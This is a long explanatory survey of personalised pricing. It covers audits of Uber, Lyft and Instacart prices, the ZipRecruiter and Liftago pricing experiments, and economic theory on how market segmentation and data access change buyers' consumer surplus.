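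These explanations are more convincing for fares before discounts than for final prices. In one test, 37 volunteers looked up the same five-mile Lyft ride in Atlanta at 8:26 one evening. Before discounts, the fares formed two main groups, at about $12.93 and $14.99. After discounts, they ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. Market conditions might explain the gap between the two groups, but most of the spread in final prices came from discounts, and both Uber and Lyft acknowledge that they use personal data to decide who gets discounts.

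Discounts have also become more common. Mark Tremblay, an economist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, led an analysis of about 20 million American rides in 2023. Uber advertised a discount on 8.5% of its rides and Lyft on 1.9%, according to Consumer Reports. By 2025 the shares were about 12% for Uber and 21% for Lyft. These figures cover all advertised discounts, including any that did not depend on personal data.

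Consumer Reports judged that 12.4% of the discounts its volunteers saw were fake, because the discounted fare was about the same as the ordinary fare that others saw. Uber disputes this method because a fare could be genuinely discounted from $12 to $11 while the median fare on the route was $10.

### Why outsiders cannot tell the practices apart

When two people see different prices, the cause could be a random test, a change in market conditions or data about the buyers. An outsider who sees only the prices can't tell which. A seller could reveal the cause by showing which data went into each price, but Uber calls this information "sensitive intellectual property", and Lyft also keeps it secret.

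Investigators can rule out a change over time as the cause of a price difference by having everyone check the price at the same moment, though Uber's response shows how hard this is when a price changes every few seconds. They can then look for a link between the price and the buyers' characteristics. If the seller is only testing prices at random, there should be no such link except by chance.

A small study can easily miss a real link, however. Suppose a seller shows the higher of two prices to 60% of its rich customers and 40% of its poor ones. An investigator with 20 volunteers of each kind would expect 12 rich and 8 poor volunteers to see the higher price. If the seller had instead tossed a coin for each volunteer, a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time, so the investigator could not rule out chance. The Instacart investigators had 193 shoppers across five tests,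 with several price groups in each, so their results do not rule out a modest link with income or race.

Investigators also have to know which characteristics to check. The Instacart team asked about income and race, but a seller might use how long someone lingers on a page or how often they abandon a cart. The academic audits used artificial shoppers, which let researchers change one characteristic at a time. But a new account lacks a long purchase history, so it may not get the prices a real customer would.

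Some prices do not fit into one category. A shopper's location describes both the person and the local market. Staples may have charged more in some places because it had fewer rivals there or because it expected residents to pay more, and these reasons are much the same. Random price tests can also lead to personalised prices later, since they provide the data a seller needs to train a model.

### What consumer groups and companies claim

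Opinions differ sharply on how common the practice is. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (Hepner, 2026), written for the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, calls surveillance pricing a "near-ubiquitous" feature of consumer retail, particularly online. Its evidence is mostly lawsuits and examples of what companies could do. In one lawsuit, California prosecutors accused Target of raising prices in its app when customers entered a shop, sometimes by $100. Target settled before a court ruled on whether the accusation was true or the practice illegal. Lawsuits against JetBlue and *The Washington Post* were still pending when Hepner testified in August 2026.

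Hedges, who testified at the same hearing and also wants to stop the practice, was more cautious, saying that its scale is hard to assess from outside. Hedges counted 3,143 American patent applications on pricing and related data collection by 23 large companies between 2015 and 2025. The largest group covered ways of gathering consumer data rather than setting prices, and a patent application doesn't show that a company uses the method. Hedges also estimated that surveillance pricing costs the average American household about $1,800 a year, but this figure assumes that the practice raises prices by 3% to 12%, so it isn't evidence of such an increase.

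Companies mostly deny personalising prices but defend personalised discounts. Spivack describes targeted discounts and loyalty programmes as the most common forms of personalised pricing. The Future of Privacy Forum developed Spivack's recommendations in consultation with companies. Published trials, such as the home decor retailer's coupon test on 20 million customers, support Spivack's description.

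People disagree about how common personalised pricing is partly because they disagree about whether discounts count. Personalised discounts are common, at least among large online retailers and ride-hailing platforms, but the public evidence of personalised list prices consists mainly of a few old cases and some unproven allegations.

Instacart distinguishes random tests from surveillance pricing. The difference matters for fairness between buyers, because random tests spread the higher prices across all kinds of buyer, whereas a seller using a model to predict who will pay more can charge the same people more every time. Hepner accepts that there is some truth in the distinction but argues that it does not matter to consumers.

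## Who paid more and who paid less when firms tested personalised prices?

Sellers can set prices at random and measure how buyers respond, which outside investigators cannot do. In 2015 ZipRecruiter let Dubé and Misra run such a test and publish the results. As far as they knew, they were the first to show what happens when a firm personalises prices on this scale.

### Two experiments at ZipRecruiter

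ZipRecruiter matches job seekers, who use it free, with employers, who pay a monthly subscription. The study covered the largest group of new customers, small businesses that usually had fewer than 50 employees and wanted to fill one to three jobs. They paid $99 a month. The service is mostly automated, so an extra customer cost the firm almost nothing, and revenue and profit were nearly the same.

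Between 28 August and 29 September 2015, 7,867 of these businesses reached the payment page for the first time. Each saw a price picked at random from $19, $39, $59, $79, $99, $159, $199, $249, $299 and $399. At $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Raising the price from $99 to $399 cut the share who subscribed by about half but increased revenue per visitor from about $24 to $44.

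Before seeing a price, each business had to describe itself and the job, including its state, the type of company and any benefits the job offered, such as health insurance. The researchers turned the answers into 133 yes-or-no features. From these, their model calculates two numbers for each business: *a*, its basic inclination to subscribe, and *b*, how strongly a higher price puts it off. The chance that it subscribes at price *p* is

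D(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(bp − a))

which falls smoothly towards zero as the price rises.

According to the model, the most profitable single price was $327, which would bring in $39.01 per visitor, 55% more than the $25.09 expected at $99. Personalised prices would bring in $46.57, a further 19%. These prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price anyone had seen. Part of the 19% therefore depends on predictions about prices that nobody had tried. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499, partly because they feared annoying customers. With that cap, the expected gain over the single price fell to 8%.

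From 27 October to 17 November, the researchers tested these predictions on more than 5,000 new small businesses. Some saw the old price, some saw a personalised price of up to $499, and the rest saw $249. The managers preferred $249 to $327 because it was close to what other firms in the industry charged and they expected to lose little profit by charging it.

| | $99 | $249 | Personalised price |
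|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Share that subscribed | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Revenue per visitor | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |
| Revenue the model predicted | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |

The predictions were close, though a little high for the old price. Raising the price to $249 for everyone increased revenue per visitor by 67%, and personalised prices brought in another 10%. The second gain is less certain, as the researchers estimated an 87% probability that personalised prices were more profitable than charging everyone $249. They didn't test the 19% gain directly, since no business in the November experiment saw $327 or a price above $499.

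ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there for at least five years. Most of the extra money had come from learning that the old price was too low, which did not require charging customers different prices.

### Which businesses gained

In November, 15% of businesses subscribed at personalised prices, the same share as at $249, but which businesses subscribed and how much they paid changed. The model predicted that about 63% of businesses would get a price below $327. Small companies and companies hiring part-time staff were more likely to be in this group. Companies that offered full-time jobs with good benefits were more likely to pay above $327.

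The experiments recorded who subscribed, but not how much the service was worth to them. The researchers estimated each business's expected consumer surplus as the area under its demand curve above the price it faced. For this type of curve, the area is

ln(1 + e^(a − bp)) / b

The businesses' average surplus fell 25%, from about $95 per visitor at a single price of $327 to $71 with uncapped personalised prices. Their loss of about $24 per visitor was three times the firm's gain of less than $8. Most businesses gained, but the minority lost far more than the majority gained.

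Adding up consumer surplus treats a dollar lost by one buyer as equal to a dollar gained by another. Someone who cares about inequality might give more weight to buyers who have little surplus. Economists can do this by replacing the ordinary average with

(average of Vʳ)^(1/r)

where V is each buyer's surplus and *r* sets how much inequality matters. When *r* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two buyers is the square root of their surpluses multiplied together. When *r* is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to low surpluses.

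Suppose personalised prices change one buyer's surplus from $10 to $20 and another's from $90 to $60. The table compares this invented case with the ZipRecruiter estimates.

| Type of average | Invented case: before | Invented case: after | ZipRecruiter: $327 for all | ZipRecruiter: personalised, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (r = 1) | $50 | $40 | $95.22 | $71.41 |
| Geometric (r = 0) | $30 | $34.64 | $57.58 | $58.28 |
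| Harmonic (r = −1) | $18 | $30 | $33.60 | $46.83 |

In both cases, personalised prices are worse for buyers by the ordinary average and better by the other two. For ZipRecruiter the result changes at an *r* of 0.06, so the geometric mean only just reverses it. The geometric mean reflects a strong preference for equality, since it counts an extra dollar for the buyer with $10 nine times as much as an extra dollar for the buyer with $90.

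It isn't clear that small businesses deserve this extra weight. Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2026) argue in *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* that favouring buyers who are willing to pay little makes sense when their low willingness to pay mainly reflects how little they can afford. A company may instead be willing to pay little because it finds staff easily without the service.

### The price used for comparison

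Most businesses gained from personalised prices relative to a price of $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. The median personalised price was $277, so at least half of the businesses would have paid more than the $249 the firm later charged. All of them would have paid more than the old price of $99.

Dubé and Misra chose $327 because they expected a maturing firm to find its most profitable single price eventually. This sensibly separates the effect of personalisation from that of a general price rise, but the best single price is itself an estimate. Two versions of a neural network gave estimates of $302 and $364, and a rough calculation that included revenue from later months gave $261. ZipRecruiter also had the experiment's results when it settled on a lower price.

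The comparison matters just as much in a study of Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. When a passenger requests a ride, Liftago invites several nearby drivers, usually four, to make offers. The passenger compares prices and waiting times, then picks one offer or declines them all. Liftago keeps 10% of the fare. In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) used 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million offers to estimate how much individual passengers dislike high fares and long waits. These estimates depend on each passenger's own past choices, whereas ZipRecruiter's prices depended on the customer's type of business.

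The researchers simulated personalised fares rather than trying them on real passengers. In the simulation, Liftago stopped the auctions and set both the fares and the drivers' pay to maximise its own profit. The simulation covered evening trips on the most common route, first without data on individual passengers and then with it.

| | Existing auctions | Platform sets fares, no personal data | Platform sets personalised fares |
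|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that lead to a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 |
| Platform's profit | $0.417m | $1.171m | $1.262m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.093m | $0.259m | $0.293m |
| Consumer surplus | $1.109m | $0.739m | $0.722m |
| Total surplus | $2.619m | $2.168m | $2.277m |

Compared with fares set without personal data, personalised fares benefit 62.5% of passengers, almost the same share as at ZipRecruiter. Passengers who are most sensitive to both price and waiting time gain the most, and their surplus nearly triples. The least sensitive passengers lose half of theirs. Consumer surplus falls by about 2% overall, but drivers earn 13% more because more passengers take a ride, and total surplus rises by 5%.

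In a simulation, personalised fares leave both passengers and drivers much worse off than the existing auctions do. Nearly all of this harm would occur even if the platform set fares without using personal data. Banning personalised fares would return about $17,000 to passengers, while going back to auctions would give them about $387,000.

The next table shows how much the estimated change in total consumer surplus depends on which price personalised pricing is compared with. The figure for ZipRecruiter's old price is from a 2017 version of Dubé and Misra's study, which put the loss compared with the best single price at 23%, not 25%.

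| Personalised prices | Compared with | Change in total consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter, no cap | Best single price, $327 | −25% |
| ZipRecruiter, capped at $499 | Best single price, $327 | −2% |
| ZipRecruiter, capped at $499 | Price later charged, $249 | −11% |
| ZipRecruiter, no cap | Old price, $99 | −47% |
| Liftago | Fares set without personal data | −2% |
| Liftago | Existing auctions | −35% |

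Buyers lose overall in every comparison. The cap greatly reduces the estimated loss at ZipRecruiter because much of that loss came from businesses that would have faced prices far above $499.

Liftago could also charge more for shorter waits, regardless of who the passenger is. Uber and Lyft already offer similar choices between price and waiting time. In the simulation, this form of second-degree discrimination raised consumer surplus by 1.65% and the platform's profit by 0.7%, compared with fares set without personal data.

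### More data did not always hurt buyers more

At ZipRecruiter, using more data to personalise prices did not always reduce consumer surplus further. Dubé and Misra explain why with an example of six buyers who value a good at $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. The good costs almost nothing to supply, and the seller's best single price is $4, which leaves the buyers with a total surplus of $3.

Suppose the seller learns which buyer has a value of $1. It sells to that buyer for $1 and still charges the others $4, so consumer surplus stays at $3. If it can also pick out the two buyers with values of $2 and $3, it charges them both $2, and consumer surplus rises to $4. If it learns every value exactly, consumer surplus falls to zero. Data can help buyers when the seller uses it to find people who would otherwise not buy, but it hurts them when it reveals who would pay more. Economic theory gives no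 general rule about which effect will be larger.

The researchers sorted ZipRecruiter's features into six groups, such as state, job category and benefits, and calculated the firm's best prices for 62 combinations of them. All 62 earned the firm more than the single price of $327 and left buyers with less total surplus. Using all six groups left buyers with 75% of the surplus they would have had at $327. The best combination for buyers, employment type and number of openings, left them with 87%, and the worst left them with about 70%.

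Some restrictions made buyers worse off than no restriction. When the firm could use only the job category, buyers had over $1 less surplus per visitor than when it could also use the employment type, company type and number of openings. The researchers concluded that a privacy law could unintentionally harm buyers if it stopped firms from using particular facts. But the differences are small next to the $24 per visitor that buyers lost when the firm used all the data instead of charging everyone $327.

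According to Elmachtoub and colleagues, a more recent field experiment by Quan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Data-Driven Price Discrimination, Regulation, and Platform Compliance*, found that more data on consumers leads to more price discrimination, and that regulation effectively reduces price discrimination. Less price discrimination does not necessarily mean more consumer surplus, though, as the example of the six buyers shows.

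Rules on data can also affect buyers in ways unrelated to price. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports an experiment in which Alibaba, China's largest online shopping platform, stopped using personal data to recommend products on its home page to 555,800 randomly chosen customers. Recommendations became concentrated on fewer products, and clicks and sales fell sharply, especially for niche merchants. The experiment measured how well the platform matched buyers with products, not what they paid, so it gives no evidence about personalised prices. But its results suggest that a ban on all uses of personal data would harm buyers more than a ban on using it to set prices.

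### How far the results carry

The consumer surplus of a buyer who pays $327 is how much more they would have paid. The first ZipRecruiter experiment tested only one higher price, $399, so the rest of the surplus estimate comes from the assumed shape of the demand curve. The neural networks used the same type of curve, so their results do not test this assumption.

*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) uses a more cautious method, calculating from observed sales the smallest and largest changes in consumer surplus that fit the data. For example, a buyer who refused a price of $249 but would accept $179 gains between $0 and $70 from the lower price. Regulators could use this method to judge a pricing scheme after it has run, instead of relying on predictions.

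The ZipRecruiter customers were also businesses, so results for small companies may not apply to poor households. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cites a trial at a large digital platform, apparently this one, as showing that more than 60% of "individual consumers" pay less, and argues that low-income households gain the most. But the study had no data on households, and the figure of more than 60% is a prediction based on a comparison with a price of $327. Dubé and Misra say that researchers still need to study how personalised prices affect consumers with different incomes.

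Both studies look at a single company that could raise prices without losing most of its customers to a rival. ZipRecruiter's managers did not expect competitors to react, and Liftago was by far the largest app of its kind in Prague at the time. ZipRecruiter's business customers also had little chance to compare prices because each had to register before seeing one, and false answers would have got them less suitable job applicants. People shopping for groceries or flights can compare prices more easily and may resent the differences more.

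Firms also differ in how much they can gain from personalising prices. Dubé and Misra cite the economist Benjamin Shiller's estimate that using demographic data to set individual prices would have raised Netflix's profit by only 0.8%. A firm with so little to gain has little reason to risk annoying its customers.

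## Can price discrimination leave buyers better off as a whole?

Personalised prices lowered total consumer surplus in every comparison at ZipRecruiter and Liftago. In those cases, customers were sorted to raise the firm's profit. If someone other than the seller divides buyers into segments, buyers as a whole can end up better off, even if the seller charges whatever it likes in each segment.

### The surplus triangle

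*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows how much better or worse off price discrimination can leave buyers as a whole. In its model, an intermediary knows the most each buyer would pay and can divide buyers into segments in any way. The seller learns only which segment a buyer belongs to, and charges the most profitable price in each segment.

Three limits apply to any such division. Consumer surplus cannot fall below zero, because buyers can refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than it does with the uniform price, because it can ignore the segments and charge everyone that price. Consumer surplus and profit together cannot exceed the largest possible total surplus. By the theorem, these are the only limits, so every combination of consumer surplus and profit that satisfies them results from some segmentation.

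In the market where values of 1, 2, 5 and 6 are equally common, the uniform price of 5 gives the seller 2.5 per buyer, and the largest possible total surplus is 3.5 per buyer. The possible outcomes fill a right-angled triangle on a graph with consumer surplus on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis.

| Outcome | Position | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
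| Lowest total surplus | Lower left corner | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Uniform price | On the bottom edge | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Buyer-optimal segmentation | Lower right corner | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Perfect price discrimination | Top corner | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The intermediary can reach the points in between by mixing segmentations. Suppose it randomly splits the buyers in half, reveals every buyer's value to the seller in one half, and uses the buyer-optimal segmentation in the other. Buyers then get an average surplus of 0.5 and the seller earns 3, so both do better than with the uniform price.

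### The buyer-optimal segmentation step by step

Banerjee and colleagues give a buyer-optimal segmentation for this market, shown here for 180 buyers, 45 with each value. The segment priced at 1 has 45, 27, 3 and 15 buyers with values 1, 2, 5 and 6. The segment priced at 2 has 18, 2 and 10 buyers with values 2, 5 and 6. Everyone else pays 5.

| | Segment priced at 1 | Segment priced at 2 | Segment priced at 5 | All buyers |
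|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with value 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Buyers with value 2 | 27 | 18 | 0 | 45 |
| Buyers with value 5 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 45 |
| Buyers with value 6 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Revenue at a price of 1 | 90 | 30 | 60 | |
| Revenue at a price of 2 | 90 | 60 | 120 | |
| Revenue at a price of 5 | 90 | 60 | 300 | |
| Revenue at a price of 6 | 90 | 60 | 120 | |
| Revenue at the price charged | 90 | 60 | 300 | 450 |
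| Consumer surplus | 114 | 46 | 20 | 180 |

In the first segment, all four prices bring in 90, so the seller loses nothing by charging 1. In the second, it earns 60 by charging 2, 5 or 6. In the third, 5 earns the most. The seller's revenue is 450, or 2.5 per buyer, the same as with the uniform price. But now everyone buys, and consumer surplus rises from 45 to 180, or from 0.25 to 1 per buyer. Nobody pays more than 5, so no buyer is worse off than before, although some gain far more than others.

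Buyers gain because high-value buyers are grouped with low-value ones, and the seller cannot tell them apart. The lowest-priced segment holds as many high-value buyers as it can before the seller would raise the price. With one more buyer of value 6, the seller would earn 96 by charging 6 but only 91 by charging 1.

The result depends on the seller choosing the lowest of several equally profitable prices, as *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) also notes. The intermediary can remove this dependence by moving one buyer with value 6 from each of the two cheaper segments to the third, which makes 1 and 2 strictly the most profitable prices in their segments. The seller then earns 457 and buyers keep 173.

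### Why it works in any market

Any segmentation that shares two features of the example is buyer-optimal. First, the price in each segment is the lowest value among its buyers, so everyone buys. Second, the seller would earn just as much from each segment at the uniform price, so segmentation does not raise its profit. The buyers therefore get all of the extra surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues show how to build such segments one at a time. The intermediary starts with all the buyers who have the lowest value and adds the same fraction of the buyers at every higher value. If it adds none, the lowest value is the best price. If it adds all of them, the segment is the whole market and the uniform price is best. At some fraction in between, these two prices are equally profitable. No other price is more profitable, because the higher-value buyers are still in their original proportions.

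In the example, that fraction is one in seven. The first segment contains the 45 buyers with value 1 and a seventh of the others, and it brings in about 64 whether the price is 1 or 5. The remaining buyers are also in their original proportions, so 5 is still the best single price for them. The intermediary repeats the procedure with value 2 and then charges the rest 5. This segmentation differs from the one in the table, but it gives buyers the same total surplus.

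A more general argument also explains the lower left corner of the triangle. If 5 is a best price in two markets, it is still a best price when they merge. The markets where 5 is a best price therefore form a convex set, a solid shape with flat faces and no dents, and each is a blend of the markets at the shape's corners. In a corner market, every value that any buyer holds is an equally profitable price. So an intermediary can split any market into segments where the seller is indifferent between charging any of the values present.

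The same division of buyers can give them the most surplus possible or none, depending on whether the seller always charges the lowest or the highest of these values. The second outcome requires splitting the third segment in the table into a group of 4 buyers with value 5 and 20 with value 6, and another group of 36 with value 5. Suppose the seller then charges 6 in every segment that contains buyers with value 6, and 5 to the last 36. It still earns 450, but only 81 people buy, compared with 90 at the uniform price, and none of them gets any surplus.

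The theorem assumes that each buyer wants one unit and can afford to pay their value. If buyers want several units and the seller can offer quantity discounts, Bergemann and colleagues find that many outcomes in the triangle remain possible, but not all. *Optimal Price Discrimination for Randomized Mechanisms* (Ko and Munagala, 2022) extends the buyer-optimal result to sellers with a publicly known price cap and to buyers with private delivery deadlines. That result fails when buyers have private budgets and the seller can charge them for a chance of getting the good. Even with two values and two budgets, there are markets in which any segmentation under which the good always sells gives the seller almost all the surplus.

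### Separating groups of buyers

Most older research is about sellers who can tell groups of buyers apart but not individual buyers. Pigou showed in 1920 that if every group's demand curve is a straight line and all the groups buy at the uniform price, charging each group its own price reduces total surplus without changing total sales.

The earlier example of groups A and B is such a case, and separate prices lowered consumer surplus there from 2.375 to 2 for a pair of buyers. The theorem implies that the best segmentation for the same buyers would raise consumer surplus to 4.25, since the largest possible total surplus is 8 and the seller earns 3.75 with the uniform price. But the intermediary would need to know each buyer's value, not just their group, to create this segmentation.

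*Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature* (Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers, 2009) separates two effects of charging groups different prices. The misallocation effect is always harmful, because some units go to people who value them less than others who go without. The output effect is the change in total sales, which can be good or bad. Varian proved in 1985 that total surplus can rise only if sales rise, and even then the increase in sales may be too small to make up for the misallocation.

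The economist Joan Robinson showed in 1933 that whether sales rise depends on how the groups' demand curves bend. If a group's demand curve is convex, each further price cut brings in more buyers than the last. Discrimination is therefore more likely to raise total surplus if the group whose price falls has the more convex demand.

Aguirre and colleagues turned this into conditions that hold for most of the demand formulas economists use. Total surplus falls if, at the uniform price, demand is at least as convex in the group whose price rises as in the other group. It rises if the two separate prices are close together and the group whose price falls has a more convex inverse demand curve (price as a function of sales). In other cases, total surplus first rises and then falls as the price difference grows. When total surplus falls, buyers must lose, because the seller never earns less by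 discriminating.

All of these conditions assume that both groups buy at the uniform price. If one group buys nothing at that price, a lower price for that group alone adds sales without raising anyone else's price, as a discount for the buyers with values 1 and 2 does in the main example.

Miravete (2025), in *On Anticompetitive Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, tested the conditions on American supermarket data from 2008 to 2011. For nearly 23,000 combinations of a product and a supermarket chain, the study compared a single price across the chain with a separate price in each shop. It predicted that separate prices would raise total surplus in 19% of cases and might lower it in 76%. Sales would rise in 26% of cases, so judging by sales alone would overstate how often price discrimination raises total surplus.

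Miravete also warns that choosing certain standard demand formulas determines the answer in advance. With straight-line demand, for example, discrimination always lowers total surplus if every group buys at the uniform price. The study did not use such formulas, but its results are still predictions, because the chains were charging nearly the same prices in all their shops. The results also concern differences between shops, which may not resemble differences between people online.

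### When more data always helps or always hurts

A regulator may not know how much a seller has already learned about its customers. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, ask when the regulator can still be sure of the effect of letting the seller learn more. In their model, data can reveal which group a buyer belongs to but never exactly how much the buyer would pay, which varies within each group.

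For groups A and B, any extra information about a buyer's group hurts buyers. In the middle row of the table, the seller has a signal that identifies the group correctly two-thirds of the time, so it charges 4.09 to buyers who seem to be in A and 3.46 to the rest. The amounts in the table are again for one buyer from each group.

| What the seller knows | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
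|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the group | 2.375 | 3.75 | 6.125 |
| The group, with two-thirds accuracy | 2.336 | 3.776 | 6.112 |
| The exact group | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Farboodi and colleagues identify three effects behind such results:

- Within each group, some buyers now pay less and others more. This helps buyers on average if the cuts and rises are equal, because people buy more when the price is low.
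- Price cuts go mostly to the more price-sensitive group. This helps buyers overall if that group buys more than the other at the prices in question. Group B buys less than group A, so here it hurts them.
- The price rises may be larger or smaller than the cuts. Here they are larger, with a rise of 0.34 and a cut of 0.29.

With other demand curves, more data always helps buyers as a whole. Suppose group C buys 4 − *p* + 6/*p* units at a price *p*, up to a price of 4, and group D buys 6 − *p*. The best prices are 2 for C and 3 for D, and the best single price is 2.5. Separate prices therefore lower C's price by 0.5 and raise D's by 0.5. But C buys more units than D at every price between 2 and 3, so its gain of 2.21 exceeds D's loss of 1.63.

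More data is always good or always bad only under two strict conditions. First, at the best price for any group, some but not all of the buyers in every other group must be willing to buy. Second, the demand curves of all the groups must be blends of just two curves. Groups A and B meet the first condition, since the best price for A is 5 and some buyers in B would pay up to 6. If no buyer in B would pay more than 4, the condition would fail, and more data could help or hurt depending on what the seller already knew.

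The condition also fails if everyone in a group values the product equally, as when data can reveal each buyer's value exactly. This is consistent with the surplus triangle, in which information can raise or lower buyers' total surplus.

Partial information can also affect total surplus differently from full information. Suppose that each group's sales fall by a fixed percentage, its elasticity, for every 1% rise in price. Aguirre and colleagues find that completely separating two such groups lowers total surplus if their elasticities differ by no more than 1. Farboodi and colleagues find that every step towards separation lowers total surplus only if the elasticities differ by no more than 0.5. If the difference is 0.75, full separation lowers total surplus, but some smaller improvement in the seller's information would raise it.

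### Who would choose the buyer-optimal segmentation?

Haghpanah and Siegel (2022) note in *A Theory of Stable Market Segmentations* that a seller with detailed data and a free choice would use perfect price discrimination. The seller would therefore not choose a form that leaves buyers better off as a whole.

An intermediary that sells its data has much the same interest as the seller. In the main example, the seller would pay up to 1 per buyer for exact values and nothing for the buyer-optimal signal. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale would also prefer to reveal exact values, because that would raise the seller's revenue. A platform that charges a flat fee per sale would be indifferent, since everyone buys in both cases.

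Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might release information for the buyers' benefit because of pressure from regulators or a longer-term business plan. A platform might, for example, accept lower fees now to attract buyers from its rivals. But the company would have to assign buyers with the same value to different segments at random. In the example, 15 of the buyers with value 6 pay 1, 10 pay 2 and 20 pay 5. Buyers who understood this would have a reason to hide their values even from a company trying to help them. The company would also need to know the overall mix of values, which platforms, data brokers and regulators rarely do, according to *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (2026).

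Haghpanah and Siegel argue that buyers who did not yet know their own values would choose the buyer-optimal segmentation, because it gives them the highest average surplus. Once buyers know their values, they may disagree, so Haghpanah and Siegel look for stable segmentations. A segmentation is stable if any proposal that changes what buyers get would leave at least one existing segment with some members worse off and none better off, so that segment would object.

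They prove that a segmentation is stable if everyone buys and no segment can take in buyers from a higher-priced segment without its own price rising. The segmentation in the table passes this test, because adding one more buyer with a value of 2 or above to the segment priced at 1 would raise its price. Other stable segmentations leave buyers with less in total, so giving buyers control over their data would not guarantee them the best outcome. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* for buyers who can switch segments freely. Consumer surplus can then be anywhere from its level under the uniform price to the buyer-optimal level.

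A regulator could also limit the data that sellers may use. *Robust Regulation of Firms' Access to Consumer Data* (2023) sets out when a database exists that never leaves buyers worse off than the uniform price would and sometimes leaves them better off. In some markets no such database exists.

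## Why can the best total for buyers be unfair among them?

A market can have several buyer-optimal segmentations. They all give buyers the same total surplus, but a buyer may do well in one and badly in another.

In the market with values of 1, 2, 5 and 6, at least two segmentations give buyers the best total. The equal-revenue segmentation, shown in the earlier table for 180 buyers, uses groups in which every value present is an equally profitable price. Bergemann and colleagues build the proportional segmentation one segment at a time, and each segment takes the same fraction of the buyers at every value above its lowest.

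Banerjee and colleagues compare the two by their surplus vectors, which list the average surplus of buyers with each value, from the lowest value to the highest.

| Buyer's value | Uniform price of 5 | Equal-revenue segmentation | Proportional segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.43 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Both segmentations give buyers an average gain of 1, the highest possible. But buyers with value 5 gain more than three times as much from the proportional segmentation as from the equal-revenue one, while buyers with value 2 gain only about a quarter as much.

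The equal-revenue segmentation also gives buyers with value 5 less surplus than buyers with value 2. Banerjee and colleagues call a segmentation monotone if buyers with higher values never get less average surplus than buyers with lower values. A uniform price is always monotone, and they suggest that people may expect the same of segmented prices. The proportional segmentation is monotone, so a segmentation can be fair in this sense without reducing buyers' total surplus.

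Buyers with value 5 do badly because their value is so close to 6. Prices of 5 and 6 are equally profitable in a group only if it has five buyers with value 6 for every one with value 5. As a result, 15 buyers with value 6 but only 3 with value 5 pay a price of 1. If their value were 4 instead of 5, more of them would get the low price. Their gain therefore depends partly on how much other people would pay.

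Surplus vectors record averages, so they also don't show differences between buyers with the same value. For example, of the 45 buyers with value 5, three gain 4 each, two gain 3 each, and 40 gain nothing.

### Who lowers the price and who gains

Ko and Munagala give a simpler example, in which half the buyers value a good at 1 and half at 3. Suppose there are 100 buyers. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it charges 3, and no buyer gains. An intermediary can instead put all 50 buyers with value 1 in a segment with 25 of the buyers with value 3. The seller earns 75 from this segment whether it charges 1 or 3, and we assume it charges 1. The 25 buyers with value 3 in the segment then gain 2 each.

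The price is low only because the segment contains buyers with value 1, yet these buyers gain nothing. No segmentation can help them, because a seller never charges less than the lowest value in a segment. Augias and colleagues describe the low price as a benefit that low-value buyers give to high-value buyers in the same segment.

In the main example, the lowest-priced segment of the equal-revenue segmentation has 90 buyers with a total surplus of 114. The 15 buyers with value 6 get 75 of this, about two-thirds.

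Buyers who would have bought anyway gain so much because a buyer-optimal segmentation does not raise the seller's profit. In effect, whatever the seller earns from new buyers goes to existing buyers as discounts. In the cheapest segment, 72 new buyers pay 1 each, which brings in 72. The 18 buyers with values 5 and 6 pay 1 instead of 5, which costs the seller 72.

However, no buyer-optimal segmentation leaves anyone worse off than the uniform price does. The objection is to how buyers share a gain, so someone who cares only about whether anyone loses would not raise it.

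### How to compare two divisions

A welfare function turns a surplus vector into a single number, so that a higher number means a better outcome. Banerjee and colleagues consider all welfare functions that meet four conditions:

- The result does not depend on which buyer gets which surplus.
- It never falls when a buyer gains.
- It never favours an uneven division over an even one with the same total.
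- It is zero when nobody gains anything.

Measures of buyers' overall welfare include the sum of their surpluses, the geometric mean of those surpluses (which economists call Nash welfare), and the surplus of the worst-off buyer.

Nash welfare and the surplus of the worst-off buyer are both zero for every segmentation of the main example, because buyers with value 1 never gain. Among the other buyers, the equal-revenue segmentation gives the worst-off a surplus of 0.4 instead of 0.14, and a geometric mean of 0.90 instead of 0.79. But a different way of counting can favor another segmentation.

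We can order one buyer of each value from the smallest surplus to the largest, then separately add up the surplus of the worst-off one, two, three and four buyers.

| Buyers counted, from the worst-off | Uniform price | Equal-revenue segmentation | Proportional segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 1.57 |
| Four | 1 | 4 | 4 |

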